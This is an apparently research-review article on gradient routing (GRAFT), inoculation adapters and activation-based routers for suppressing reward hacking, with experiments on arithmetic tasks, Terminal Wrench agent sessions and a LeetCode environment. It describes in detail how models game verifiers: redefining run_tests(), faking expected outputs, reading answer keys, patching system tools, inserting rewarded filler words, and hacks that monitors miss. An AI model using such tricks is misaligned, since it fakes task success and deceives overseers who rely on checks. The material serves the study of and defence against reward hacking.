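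These hacks are an easy case for this kind of generalisation. "Actually" and "indeed" fit the same place in a sentence and are rewarded on the same questions. The quarantine can learn from flagged answers to add a filler word to answers about colour, which is most of what the undetected hack requires. Deleting a constraint check and replacing a whole test function have less in common than these two hacks do.

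The deployed model's hack rate also took time to fall, and in some of the small tasks it declined only after the total reward had stopped rising. Ward and colleagues ran every method until its behaviour had settled, so their results come from the end of long runs. A developer who stopped training when the reward levelled off could deploy a model that still hacks.

### Anchors with a penalty

The monitor does affect the reward in GRAFT's anchor episodes, which are one in five episodes here. Flagged answers in these episodes get a penalty of 2. On a color question, a correct answer in an anchor episode earns −0.9 if it contains "actually", 1.1 if it contains "indeed", and 1.0 if it contains neither word.

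The penalty in the anchors could explain why flagged hacks disappear, but it doesn't explain well why undetected hacks do too, because those are common even when the penalty applies to every episode. Ward and colleagues also ran GRAFT without anchors, and its average hack rates were about as low. But task performance fell to nearly zero in two of the six tasks and below the untrained model's in another. A model that can no longer give sensible answers also produces few hacks, so the low average without anchors is partly uninformative.

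A further experiment used the prompts that don't reward hacking as anchors, with no penalty, so the monitor did not affect any reward. GRAFT's deployed model did not hack and still improved at the tasks, even with 16 target episodes for each anchor episode. After penalty training with the same kind of anchors, the model still hacked in five of the six tasks, even when anchors made up half the data.

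This version separates routing from reward penalties more cleanly, but the gain in task performance may come from the anchors. Training on the anchors alone often performed better than GRAFT, though GRAFT needed fewer anchor episodes. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the shared weights can be exposed to many hacks without learning them, but it provides weaker evidence about whether hackable episodes teach the deployed model anything useful.

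### Flagging one detectable hack in ten

Real monitors also miss some hacks of the kinds they are meant to catch. To imitate this, Ward and colleagues made the monitor flag each detectable hack with a probability of 1, 0.5, 0.25 or 0.1. The monitor still flagged none of the hacks in its blind spot, so at the lowest setting it flagged fewer than one hack in ten overall.

At every setting, GRAFT's deployed model hacked less than a model trained with a penalty. In many of the tasks, GRAFT still reduced hacking considerably when the monitor flagged only a tenth of the detectable hacks.

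The mask by itself does very little at that setting. Suppose the monitor flags a detectable hack with probability $r$, and all hacks have the same advantage. An unflagged hack gives each adapter an update of 1, and a flagged one gives the quarantine an update of 2. The fraction of the total update that reaches the shared weights is then

$$
\frac{1-r}{(1-r)+(1-r)+2r}=\frac{1-r}{2}.
$$

The fraction is 50 per cent with no flags and 45 per cent at a recall of $r=0.1$. For hacks in the blind spot, it is always 50 per cent. If the adapters learned in proportion to these updates, GRAFT at a recall of 0.1 would hack nearly as much as GRAFT without routing. A large drop in hacking requires either something that amplifies the small initial difference between the adapters or a contribution from the anchors.

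This result is the closest reinforcement learning counterpart to the supervised experiments with missing labels, in which leakage stayed low with up to 40 per cent of the unwanted text unlabelled. The recall sweep leaves a larger share unlabelled, since most hacks are not flagged, but it reports hack rates rather than leakage relative to exposure.

The comparison puts the penalty at a disadvantage at low recall, because Ward and colleagues kept it at 2 throughout. The average penalty for a detectable hack is therefore $2r$, where $r$ is the recall. At a recall of 0.1 this is 0.2, less than the full bonuses of 0.3 for filler words and 0.9 for flattery, so even detectable hacks increase the average reward. A larger penalty would suppress them, as the penalties of 5 and 10 did in the main comparison, but training would still favour a shift to undetected hacks.

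GRAFT lowered hack rates, but its models often did worse on the intended task than models trained with a penalty. This is probably partly because ablating the quarantine also removes whatever it learned about the task. In the main comparison, the deployed models still did better at the tasks than the untrained model.

### Swapping what the monitor can see

Ward and colleagues also swapped the flagged and unflagged forms of the hack in three of the tasks. GRAFT still reduced hacking to around zero in the city and persona tasks, but in the addition task the deployed model hacked in about 60 per cent of its answers.

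They attribute the good results to the monitor still catching a substantial fraction of the hacks in the city and persona tasks. In the addition task, hacks containing "indeed", the word that triggers the original monitor, make up 11.9 of the initial 14.7 percentage points of hacking. If the swap exchanges the two groups exactly, the new monitor catches only the other 2.8 points, or 19 per cent of the initial hacks.

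The initial fraction can't be the whole explanation, because GRAFT works in the object task, where the monitor starts out catching only 20 per cent of hacks. What happens later in training probably matters more. In the object task, only answers that the monitor flags can earn the full bonus. In the addition task after an exact swap, an answer with "indeed" and two other filler words earns the full bonus and escapes the monitor. The most common hack at the start would then also be undetected and fully rewarded, so flagged hacks could become rarer during training, leaving few examples to train the quarantine on.

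The failure also shows that the design of the tasks matters. In the original tasks, ordinary training favours hacks that the monitor catches. A developer can't arrange this for a real system, and a monitor that misses the hack that earns the most reward would be in the same position as the swapped addition monitor. The recall sweep suggests that GRAFT can tolerate many missed hacks if the flagged ones are a random sample of the detectable kind, but the swapped addition task suggests that it may tolerate far fewer if the misses include the kind of hack that training favours.

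### When the model stops attempting the task

Routing leaves hacks fully rewarded, which can prevent the model from learning the task at all. The risk is greatest in the sorting task because a model can't both sort a list and copy it unsorted, whereas it can add "indeed" to a correct answer.

For example, the list 3 8 5 1 6 sorts to 1 3 5 6 8. The task reward is the fraction of positions that match the sorted list, so a copy of the original earns 0.2 for the 5 in the middle. The hack bonus is the fraction of positions that match the original list, minus the 0.2 that a correct answer would match by chance. The copy therefore earns a bonus of 0.8, and a correctly sorted list earns none. Simply adding the two rewards gives both answers 1.0, but copying is much easier to learn.

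In the standard version, prompts that don't reward copying ask for only the sorted list, in a fixed format. The model can use this instruction to recognise those prompts and learn to sort on them. Ward and colleagues also built a harder version without the instruction, where the only sign that copying won't be rewarded is that the list starts with its largest number. The model did not learn to use this sign and copied every list.

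On a prompt where copying earns no bonus, a group of identical copies all get the same low reward, so every advantage is zero. The group also contains no honest answer for training to reinforce. GRAFT could not recover because it changes neither the rewards nor, in this situation, the model's answers. A penalty did slightly better at the intended task because it sometimes removed the gain from copying, which encouraged the model to try sorting. A monitor that caught enough of the copies could solve the problem by removing their reward.

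Ward and colleagues suggest that a developer with several monitors could use some to set the reward and others to route episodes. A developer with only one monitor can adjust the proportion of penalised anchors.

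## Supervised fine-tuning on recorded agent sessions: a 32-billion-parameter model

In the small text tasks, the number of undetected hacks in training depended on what the model sampled. Ward and colleagues also ran a supervised experiment with a large number of undetected hacks, fixed in advance. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open model, on recordings of other models working at a computer terminal. They used the supervised version of GRAFT, which keeps the adapters and the mask but has no reward.

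### Recordings of agents at a terminal

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) collected tasks from five public benchmarks for AI agents that work through a command line. Each task, such as writing a script, configuring a service or training a model, comes with its own automated verifier. While reviewing one such benchmark, they had noticed that an agent could bypass more than 15 per cent of the verifiers.

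To find more of these weaknesses, they took 1,860 tasks and added a prompt telling the agent to pass the verifier without solving the task as intended. After more than 40,000 attempts, 395 tasks had produced at least one hack. Further attempts and checks confirmed 331 of them as hackable. The published sessions come from three models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4:

| Session | Agent told to hack | Number |
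|---|---|---|
| Hack | Yes | 3,632 |
| Honest solution | Yes | 1,216 |
| Attempt that earned no reward | Yes | 1,441 |
| Honest solution | No | 2,352 |

The hacks are much more varied than those in the arithmetic game. In 2,243 sessions, the agent wrote something that passed the tests but contained no real logic. It made up the expected output in 1,071 sessions, read the verifier's source code or an answer key in 529, and replaced or patched system tools in 428. Some sessions belong to several of these categories.

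### One hack in five labelled

Ward and colleagues built a training set from the honest sessions of agents that had not been told to hack and an equal number of hacking sessions. They removed the prompt that elicited the hacks from the hacking sessions, and dropped all sessions longer than 16,384 tokens, about 9 per cent of the total. They took the sessions from 232 of the tasks and kept the other 99 for testing.

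They then labelled a random fifth of the hacks. Out of every 100 training sessions, 50 are honest, 10 are labelled hacks and 40 are unlabelled hacks, so hacks make up about 44 per cent of the unlabelled data. This imitates a monitor that never flags an honest session but finds only 20 per cent of hacks, perhaps because people have to check each one.

The mask therefore keeps only a fifth of the hacks from updating the shared weights. By the formula used for the small tasks, 40 per cent of the total update from hacks still reaches those weights, compared with 50 per cent without routing, so the mask alone would hardly help.

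Two of the comparison methods use filtering. Oracle filtering removes every hack, including the unlabelled ones, which a real developer could not do. Monitor filtering removes only the labelled hacks. Ward and colleagues also tried inoculation prompts and a method that reverses the gradients of labelled hacks so that the model learns to avoid them.

### Hacking with and without a request

Each trained model attempted the 99 test tasks, with up to 64 turns per task. Each task's own code graded the result, and a smaller language model, GPT-5.4 nano, judged whether the session was a hack. A solution counted as correct only if it passed that grading and the judge did not flag it.

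Ward and colleagues ran the tasks with and without the prompt that Bercovich and colleagues had used to elicit hacks. That prompt tells the agent that it is an authorised tester looking for weaknesses in the verification and should not complete the task in the intended way.

| Model | Hack rate with the hack-eliciting prompt | Hack rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | About 30% | Below about 5% |
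| Oracle filtering | About 30% | Below about 5% |
| GRAFT without routing | About 80% | Below about 5% |
| GRAFT, after ablation | 0% | Below about 5% |

With the prompt, GRAFT's deployed model solved as many tasks correctly as the model trained with oracle filtering. Ward and colleagues read its sessions and found that it never tried to hack and always attempted an honest solution. GRAFT without routing hacked on about 80 per cent of the tasks, so deleting an adapter alone does not produce this result.

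The model trained under oracle filtering never trained on a hack, so its 30 per cent hack rate is not leakage. It hacks about as often as the untrained model does when asked to. If GRAFT had only kept hacking out of the shared weights, its deployed model should also have hacked on about 30 per cent of the tasks. It hacked on none, so training seems to have made it less likely to hack when asked than it was at the start. Ward and colleagues point out that this may be undesirable, since the model is not following an instruction. A company could not use such an agent to test its own verifiers, for example.

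The results without the prompt are much less clear. Only ordinary training and monitor filtering produced hack rates above about 5 per cent. GRAFT without routing also stayed below that level, and the model solved more tasks correctly than it did with full GRAFT. This complicates the comparison between GRAFT and monitor filtering. That comparison would otherwise be the best test of the quarantine, because the same hacks reach the shared weights under both methods. GRAFT had a lower hack rate than monitor filtering, but deleting one of two jointly trained adapters may account for much of the difference.

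### What zero in 99 allows

With the hack-eliciting prompt, each model attempted each task once. For zero hacks in $n=99$ attempts, the upper end of the 90 per cent Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions, is

$$
\frac{z^2}{n+z^2}=\frac{1.645^2}{99+1.645^2}\approx 0.027.
$$

A true hack rate of 2 or 3 per cent is still plausible, because a model that hacks on 3 per cent of tasks would complete 99 independent tasks without a hack about one time in 20. A rate near 30 per cent is not plausible, so chance in the choice of tasks can't explain the gap between GRAFT and oracle filtering.

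The interval does not cover variation between training runs, and Ward and colleagues trained each method only once. They trained GRAFT with eight seeds in the arithmetic game, and the deployed models behaved similarly. This is somewhat reassuring, but that experiment used a different model and a different kind of training.

Small differences matter more without the prompt, but 99 tasks are too few to show them. Five hacks in 99 single attempts would give a 90 per cent interval of roughly 2.5 to 10 per cent. Ward and colleagues ran most of the main methods four times on each task in this condition, which helps, though it adds no new tasks. They ran ordinary training and monitor filtering only once per task. The data are insufficient to rank the methods that stayed below 5 per cent.

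### Why the rate could fall below the untrained model's

A simplified calculation suggests how routing could make a model less willing to hack than it was before training. It is an inference from the training rules, which Ward and colleagues did not test. Suppose that a session involves a single choice between hacking and solving the task honestly, and that the pre-ablation model hacks with probability

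$$
p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+r+f)}},
$$

where $b$ is the contribution of the frozen base model, $r$ that of the shared weights and $f$ that of the quarantine. In supervised training, each hack pushes $r$ and $f$ up in proportion to $1-p$, and each honest session pushes them down in proportion to $p$. Labelled hacks push only $f$, with double strength. Leaving out the anchor updates, the changes over 100 sessions are proportional to

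$$
\Delta r = 40(1-p)-50p = 40-90p,
$$

$$
\Delta f = 40(1-p)-50p+2\cdot 10(1-p) = 60-110p.
$$

If both adapters learn at the same rate, the total stops changing at $p=0.5$, the share of hacks in the whole training set. The pre-ablation model's behaviour is stable at that point, but $\Delta r=-5$ and $\Delta f=+5$, so the shared weights keep moving away from hacking and the quarantine keeps moving towards it. Deleting the quarantine then leaves a model with a negative $r$, which hacks less than the untrained model.

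In this calculation, $r$ rises until $p$ reaches 44 per cent, then falls. The shared weights would learn some hacking early and lose it later. Some of the small reinforcement learning tasks showed a similar pattern, in which the deployed model's hack rate fell only after the reward levelled off, although rewards complicate the comparison.

The calculation predicts the direction of the effect but not its size, since a real session involves many choices. It also assumes that labelled and unlabelled hacks depend on the same tendency, which is likely when the labels are random. If the labels covered only one recognisable kind of hack, the quarantine could learn that kind separately, and training would not push the shared weights away from the other kinds. Ward and colleagues list the random labels as a limitation because real labelling errors depend on what is in the session.

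### Training the unwanted adapter first

GRAFT trains both adapters at the same time. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, train the unwanted one first, in three steps:

1. Train a LoRA adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait.
2. Freeze this adapter, leave it attached, and train a second adapter on the real task data, which shows both wanted and unwanted traits.
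3. Remove the first adapter and deploy the model with the second.

The idea is that the frozen adapter already makes the unwanted part of the data likely, so training pushes the second adapter less toward learning it. In most of their experiments, attaching the frozen adapter lowered the loss at the start of the second step, which fits this explanation.

They tested the method in nine set-ups with models from five families. In one, every training answer was in French and gave dangerous advice about extreme sports. The model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming harmful in general. Routing whole examples would not work on this data, because each example contains both traits and would go entirely to the quarantine. Inoculation adapters also need no labels on the task data, only separate examples of the unwanted trait. Examples from an unrelated source worked about as well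 as matching ones.

On average, the basic method suppressed unwanted traits more strongly than inoculation prompting or preventative steering, but it kept less of the wanted trait. Two variants with trainable gates, which learn when to weaken the frozen adapter, kept more of the wanted trait and suppressed less of the unwanted one. The confidence intervals are wide, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Riché and colleagues also designed three of the nine set-ups to be difficult for inoculation prompting.

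One of those three used French answers encoded with a letter-shifting cipher. An inoculation prompt can't bring out a skill the model does not yet have, and prompting did not stop the model from learning the cipher. With a frozen adapter that already contained the cipher, the model learned to answer in French but did not reliably learn to encode it.

The frozen adapter has to contain the right trait. When Riché and colleagues replaced it with random weights of the same overall size, they got results similar to those of ordinary training. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait helped in several set-ups but suppressed less than the correct one.

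For the comparison on Terminal Wrench, Ward and colleagues trained the quarantine on the labelled hacks alone, froze it, and then trained the shared weights on everything else. GRAFT outperformed this version. They conclude that a fixed adapter that makes unlabelled hacks likely in advance does not fully explain GRAFT's results. In the simplified calculation above, freezing $f$ means that $r$ stops moving once $p$ reaches 44 per cent, whereas under GRAFT the two keep separating. This agrees with the result but does not confirm the explanation. The comparison also used a single training run per method, and the frozen adapter was trained on only a tenth of the data.

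According to the LessWrong post *inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting*, direct requests for the unwanted trait often bring it out more strongly in models trained with inoculation adapters than in a model trained only on safe data. GRAFT showed the reverse on Terminal Wrench, where the safe-data model was the one that hacked when asked. The tasks and traits are too different to attribute the opposite results to the methods alone. Also according to the post, nobody has studied inoculation adapters in reinforcement learning, where they would probably distort the model's exploration, as inoculation prompts do.

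### Hacks and honest sessions recorded under different prompts

In Ward and colleagues' training set, every hack comes from an agent that was told to hack, while the honest sessions come from agents that weren't. Deleting the prompt from the record doesn't undo its influence on what the agent wrote. An agent told it is an authorised tester may refer to its assignment or describe its work as a search for a bypass. The hacking and honest sessions may therefore differ in style as well as behaviour.

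*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) provides evidence of such a difference. GPT-5.4 rated sessions for suspicion on a scale from 0 to 1. The median was 0.05 for honest sessions recorded without the prompt and 0.94 for sessions in which the agent had been told to hack but did not. Some of the latter may still contain text from the prompt, which would raise their scores. Terminal Wrench also includes versions of the hacks that a language model rewrote to remove explicit references to hacking. Belenky and colleagues tuned their filter to flag too much rather than too little, and it flagged mentions of the assigned role in 34.3 per cent of these rewritten versions.

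Much of what identifies a hack seems to be in the agent's commentary. With the threshold set to flag 5 per cent of honest sessions, Bercovich and colleagues' judge caught 82 per cent of the original hacks, but only 44 per cent after they removed the commentary and left the commands and outputs. The recording models are a less likely source of the difference between hacks and honest sessions, because each model produced a similar share of both. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 41 per cent of the hacks and 42 per cent of the honest sessions recorded without the prompt.

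GRAFT's quarantine may have partly learned this style, though this is an untested inference. If it did, the experiment was easier than it looks, because labelled and unlabelled hacks would share an obvious feature unrelated to the exploit. The test also elicits hacks with the same prompt used for the recordings, which encourages the style that ablation may have removed. A deployed model could lose that style and still take shortcuts while describing them as ordinary work. Such shortcuts would be most likely to appear without the prompt, where the experiment can't distinguish the methods, and a judge that relies on commentary might miss them.

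Style can't be the only explanation, however. With the prompt, the deployed model attempted honest solutions, so its actions had changed as well as its wording. Adding honest solutions from agents that had been told to hack would help separate the two explanations. Ward and colleagues left out all 1,216 of these sessions. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 1,027 of them, so a new experiment would also have to balance the recording models. A similar confound can arise in LeetCode training that mixes supplied hacks with the model's own answers.

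### Hacks in the anchor updates

Ward and colleagues accept a few hacks in the supervised anchor updates because the dataset is fixed. Of every 10,000 unlabelled sessions, 100 were anchors, and about 44 of those were hacks. In the simplified calculation, the anchors could push $r$ towards hacking by at most about 0.4 per 100 sessions, while the other updates push it away from hacking by 5.

Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because the deployed model generates the anchor episodes and the reward determines their weight. Suppose the model answers a hard anchor problem 16 times, fails 15 times and succeeds once with a hack that the environment rewards. The standard GRPO advantage of the hack is $\sqrt{15}\approx 3.9$, and each failure has an advantage of about −0.26. Training therefore reinforces a rare hack especially strongly, and the deployed model hacks more often in later rounds.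 If it eventually hacks in all 16 answers, every advantage in the group is zero, and the reward provides no signal to move it back towards honest solutions.

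## LeetCode training that mixes supplied hacks with the model's own

Some experimenters add another model's hacks to on-policy reinforcement learning, because the model being trained may need many steps to find a hack by itself. The supplied hacks differ from the rest of the batch in who wrote them as well as in what they do. A 2026 experiment on LeetCode programming problems shows how this difference can make gradient routing look much better than it is.

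### A test function the model can replace

The experiment used an environment that Wong, Engels and Nanda introduced in *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026). The model writes Python solutions to medium and hard LeetCode problems. The environment grades each solution by calling a function named run_tests(), which checks it against the problem's test cases. The prompt names this function in one short sentence and doesn't say that the model can change it. But if an answer contains its own definition of run_tests(), that definition replaces the real one. A version that returns immediately, or prints results without checking them, earns full reward whether or not the solution is correct.

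An answer counts as a hack if it passes the model's own run_tests() but fails the original tests. If it redefines run_tests() and also solves the problem, it counts as a correct answer with an attempted hack.

Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09 per cent of its answers. That makes it a cleaner starting point for measuring leakage than the primed model in the arithmetic game, which already hacked in 4.7 per cent of its answers. Qwen3-4B learned to hack in every run, usually within 80 to 100 steps of GRPO. By the end, it hacked in about 79 per cent of its answers on test problems, and in another 14 per cent it solved the problem but redefined the function anyway.

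The researchers used a monitor with access to the original tests to filter every hack out of the training data, but the hack rate still rose to 0.9 per cent. They suggest that attempted hacks caused the rise, because correct answers that redefined run_tests() stayed in the data and became more common. A routing mask based on the same monitor would also let those answers update the shared weights. Penalising the hacks this monitor flagged, instead of filtering them out, kept hacking at about zero.

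Ward and colleagues' own LeetCode tests used a different format, so their hack rates are not comparable with the ones here.

### Why experimenters supply hacks

Waiting for hacks to emerge is expensive. A run in the LeetCode environment took about three hours on four H200 GPUs. The project's funding page, Manifund's *Mitigating Reward Hacking Through RL Training Interventions*, lists computing costs of $7,909.

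In other environments, hacking may hardly emerge at all. For *Investigating reward hacking*, the AI research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit and trained Qwen3 models on them, mainly the 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions. The researchers varied the number of turns, the mix of exploits and the training settings, but the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. EleutherAI considered such a prompt too unlike ordinary training and switched to supervised fine-tuning on examples of exploits.

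The fine-tuning data covered 13 kinds of exploit, and the test covered the other 13. When asked to look for hacks, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35 per cent of the new exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS-20B still hacked in about 25 per cent of cases, but Qwen3-32B did so in fewer than 5 per cent.

This matters for the Terminal Wrench experiment, in which Ward and colleagues fine-tuned the same model, Qwen3-32B. The low hack rates there without the hack-eliciting prompt may be due to the model as much as to the methods. The differences between the methods might have been clearer in a model where learned hacking spreads more readily.

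### Four supplied hacks in every batch

The 2026 experiment mentioned earlier was run by a pseudonymous researcher, wassname. In its first half, wassname tried to replace the monitor with a direction in the model's activations. The second half produced the result cited earlier, suppressing about 63 per cent of hacking without labels.

To find the direction, wassname took about 20 LeetCode problems, each with an honest solution and a hack, and ran both through the model. The hacking direction is the average difference between the two sets of activations:

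$$
v_{\text{hack}}=\operatorname{mean}\big(h_{\text{hack}}-h_{\text{clean}}\big).
$$

During training, the router scores each answer by how strongly its representation points along this direction. High-scoring answers update only a quarantined LoRA adapter, and uncertain ones can also update the shared adapter. The method needs only the synthetic pairs, with no labels on the training answers.

On a single graphics processor, a run would have taken more than 40 hours. To shorten it to five, wassname used smaller batches and put four hacks from a teacher model into each one for the first 30 steps. The other 28 or so answers in each batch came from Qwen3-4B itself. The deployed model's hack rates were:

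| Direction used by the router | Hack rate after ablation |
|---|---|
| No routing | 32.3% |
| Hack against honest solution | 0.0% |
| Vampires against werewolves | 0.0% |
| Random direction | 9.4% |

The vampire direction was a placebo, but it worked as well as the hacking direction. This is probably because all the answers supplied by the teacher were hacks, while Qwen wrote almost everything else. A router could therefore keep hacks out of the shared adapter by separating the teacher's text from Qwen's, without distinguishing hacks from honest solutions.

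A short calculation suggests why an unrelated direction could be enough. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the average activations on supplied and self-generated answers, and $\sigma_v$ is the spread of scores within each group along a direction $v$ of length 1, the separation between the groups is

$$
\frac{|v\cdot\Delta|}{\sigma_v}.
$$

When the two writers differ strongly, $\Delta$ is large, and $v$ can separate them even if it is only slightly aligned with $\Delta$. Directions taken from real text may often be aligned enough. A random direction usually is not, because in 1,000 dimensions its typical cosine with $\Delta$ is only about 0.03. However, unlike the other two directions, the random one also lay outside the part of the activation space that the adapter could use, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of meaning.

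The evaluation sets are also small. Each measurement uses 32 prompts, so a single answer changes the rate by about 3 percentage points, and a rate of 9.4 per cent is three hacks. Zero hacks in 32 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8 per cent, by the same 90 per cent Wilson interval as before. The difference between routing and no routing is probably real, but the difference between the placebo and the random direction could easily be due to chance.

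Routing did keep the teacher's hacks from training the shared adapter in this experiment. Those hacks probably supplied much of the early reinforcement. In a hypothetical group of eight answers, with one supplied hack and seven failures, the hack's reward is 0.875 above the average and each failure's is 0.125 below it. These differences are the advantages in wassname's version of GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation. All the positive reinforcement in such a group comes from the teacher's text, so a router that detects the teacher's style captures all of it. Detecting that style would not help with a hack that the model discovers for itself.

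### Testing the directions on the model's own answers

To remove the confound, wassname trained the model without a teacher, saved the first checkpoint that produced both hacks and honest solutions, and collected its answers. The next test measured how well different directions could pick out the hacks.

The score was $F_{0.5}$, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged answers that are hacks) and recall $R$ (the share of hacks that get flagged), and gives more weight to precision:

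$$
F_{0.5}=\frac{1.25\,PR}{0.25\,P+R}.
$$

A perfect classifier scores 1. The table compares directions from the true labels, pairs the model wrote, hand-written pairs, and the vampire placebo. Each row is a place in the model where wassname measured these directions.

| Place in the model | True labels | Self-generated pairs | Hand-written pairs | Vampire placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main activations | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
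| Weight gradients | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Inner activations of the adapter | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Output of the adapter | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

No direction found without labels scored above 0.5. Even a rule that flagged every answer would score 0.35 if 30 per cent of the answers were hacks. In the gradients, the placebo did better than the hand-written pairs. The direction fitted to the true labels reached only 0.69, so part of the problem may be that a single direction is too simple to describe these hacks. Full training runs confirmed that the directions did not work as routers.

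Activation signals may still be useful for changing the reward. *When Reward Hacking Rebounds* (Wu, 2026) uses signals from the model's internal representations to modify advantages during reinforcement learning, and reports that this suppresses hacking more robustly than steering activations during generation. However, this approach loses the main benefit of routing, because the detector then affects which behavior the training rewards.

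The choice of $F_{0.5}$ rests on the assumption that routing tolerates missed hacks but needs accurate flags. According to wassname, nobody had tested this, because both earlier papers on gradient routing varied only the share of missing labels. That is true of Cloud and colleagues, but Shilov and colleagues also varied the share of wanted text that was wrongly flagged in their bilingual experiment. Their results come from supervised training with random errors, so the assumption remains untested for hacks in reinforcement learning. False flags could be harmful there because correct answers to hard LeetCode problems are rare, and each wrongly flagged one trains only the adapter that the developer will remove.

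### Starting one adapter closer to hacking

The second half of the experiment had no router. Both adapters trained on every answer, and only their starting values differed. If one adapter already represented hacking, it might absorb most of what the model learned from hacks.

The starting values came from a modified version of CorDA, a method that initialises LoRA adapters from the model's existing weights and its activations on sample data. The first adapter started from the hacking direction with a positive sign, and the second with a negative sign. After training, wassname reset the first adapter to its starting values instead of zero, presumably because those values contained part of the original model. In a control run, wassname swapped the signs.

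| Starting values | Hack rate before ablation | Hack rate after ablation | Problems solved after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine towards hacking | 52.9% | 19.5% | 17.2% |
| Signs reversed | – | 22% | 15% |

Ablation removed $(52.9-19.5)/52.9$, or about 63 per cent, of the hacking in the main run. This is a much weaker result than in the first experiment, where ablation reduced hacking to zero, but it comes from answers the model generated itself.

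The control makes it doubtful that the starting values were responsible. With the signs reversed, the quarantine started further from hacking and the shared adapter closer to it. If that mattered, ablation should have left much more hacking, but the difference was 2.5 percentage points, less than one answer in a set of 32. While wassname sees some effect of the sign in these results, the evaluation is too small to establish one.

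Much of the reduction could instead come from removing half of a jointly trained adapter. In the arithmetic game, GRAFT without routing also hacked less after ablation than an ordinarily trained model. To separate the two effects, wassname would have needed a run that trained two neutrally initialised adapters and then removed one. The runs with other starting values kept the whole adapter and lasted 40 steps instead of 30, but they do show that changing the starting values alone did not prevent hacking.

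wassname's alternative to supplying hacks was to start training from a checkpoint that had just begun to hack. Ablation could not undo what that checkpoint had already learned, so some of the remaining 19.5 per cent could date from before the two adapters existed. The effect may be small, since hacking had only just appeared.

### What supplied hacks do to a comparison

A batch that mixes supplied and self-generated answers can be easier for a router than either supervised fine-tuning or on-policy reinforcement learning, because who wrote an answer can indicate whether it is a hack. In the early steps of wassname's first experiment, authorship identified the hacks almost perfectly. A router can't use this clue when every example comes from the same writers or from the model itself.

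One remedy, which wassname suggests, is to supply as many honest solutions as hacks. This helps, but an answer's source still helps predict whether it is a hack as long as the model rarely hacks on its own. With four supplied hacks, four supplied solutions and 24 self-generated answers containing no hacks, a router that flagged every supplied answer would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5. Its $F_{0.5}$ would be 0.56, higher than any label-free direction achieved on the model's own answers. It would also send the supplied honest solutions to the quarantine.

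Supplying solutions also changes the mix of training material, which can affect how often the model hacks regardless of the router. For example, Wong and colleagues found that including easier problems can reduce hacking. A comparison therefore needs an unrouted run with exactly the same supplied answers.

Replaying hacks from earlier in a run could cause a milder version of the same confound, because an older version of the model may write differently from the current one. If most of the replayed answers are hacks, a router based on activations could separate old text from new. An experimenter could check for this by measuring the router's precision and recall on newly generated answers alone, and by including a placebo direction, as wassname did.

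The confound does not apply in the same way to Ward and colleagues' reinforcement learning results. They primed the model for the arithmetic game on recorded hacks, but before adding the adapters, and the monitor then sorted only episodes that the model generated during training. The monitor also checked for a specific change to the test function, so a difference in writing style could not have triggered it.

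## Routing whole episodes or single tokens

In the arithmetic game, the monitor checks only the test function, but Ward and colleagues' mask covers every token of a flagged answer, including the reasoning and the arithmetic. A narrower mask could cover only the tokens that rewrite the test. Gradient routing allows either mask, and Cloud and colleagues routed single words in several supervised experiments. No published reinforcement learning experiment seems to route hacks by token or to compare that with routing whole episodes, so the choice between them rests on argument and on evidence from related methods.

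### What each mask lets through

GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, so the tokens where the model plans a hack get the same credit as the tokens where it carries the hack out. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states the equal advantage as a theorem for rewards that depend only on the finished answer.

The following episode is invented for illustration and comes from no experiment. A model writes 200 tokens, 20 of which replace the test function. The monitor flags the episode, and its advantage is 1.155, as for the flagged hacks in the earlier group of eight. GRPO averages over the tokens, so each one carries 1.155/200, or about 0.0058, of credit. With GRAFT's coefficients, the credit divides as follows:

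| Mask | Credit to the shared weights | Credit to the quarantine |
|---|---|---|
| Whole episode | 0 | 2.309 |
| Only the 20 tokens that edit the test | 1.039 | 1.270 |
| None, because the monitor missed the hack | 1.155 | 1.155 |

With token-level routing, 180 tokens, or 90 per cent of the credit, still reinforce the shared weights, so a detected hack trains those weights almost as strongly as an undetected one would. Episode-level routing blocks all of this credit, but anything the model learns from honest work in the episode is then stored only in the quarantined weights, and ablation deletes it.

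Tokens that receive the same credit can, however, change the model by different amounts. The gradient on a sampled token's logit is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token. A token with a probability of 99 per cent therefore gets a fiftieth of the gradient of one with a probability of 50 per cent. As a result, boilerplate contributes less to the update than its length suggests, and tokens where the model had plausible alternatives contribute more.

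### Filler and plans

Much of the credit on the other 180 tokens may do little harm. Opening phrases and restatements of the problem appear in successful and failed answers alike, so their positive and negative credit can cancel out over many episodes. But credit adds up on a sentence such as "the test file is editable, so I can make it return True", because it appears mostly in answers that go on to hack, and those answers earn full reward. The prompt in the arithmetic game asks the model to reason before it returns the files, so the model could easily write such a sentence outside the 20 tokens.

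If a hack needs a plan and then an edit, its probability is

$$
P(\text{hack})=P(\text{plan})\times P(\text{edit}\mid\text{plan}).
$$

Masking the edit keeps the shared weights from learning the second factor directly. But a pretrained model can already write a function that returns True, so this factor may be high from the start. Suppose it is 0.8, and training the shared weights raises the probability of a plan from 0.02 to 0.5. The deployed model's hack rate would rise from 1.6 to 40 per cent, even though those weights were never trained on an edit.

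Absorption might limit the damage. The planning tokens train both adapters, as an unflagged example does, but the quarantine could take most of the update if its features for tampering are already active. This is plausible because the gradient of a late token also passes through the model's activations at earlier positions, so training the quarantine on the 20 edit tokens also changes how it processes the plan. But the same mechanism weakens the mask. Tokens after the edit depend on the edit, so their gradients also train how the shared weights process it.

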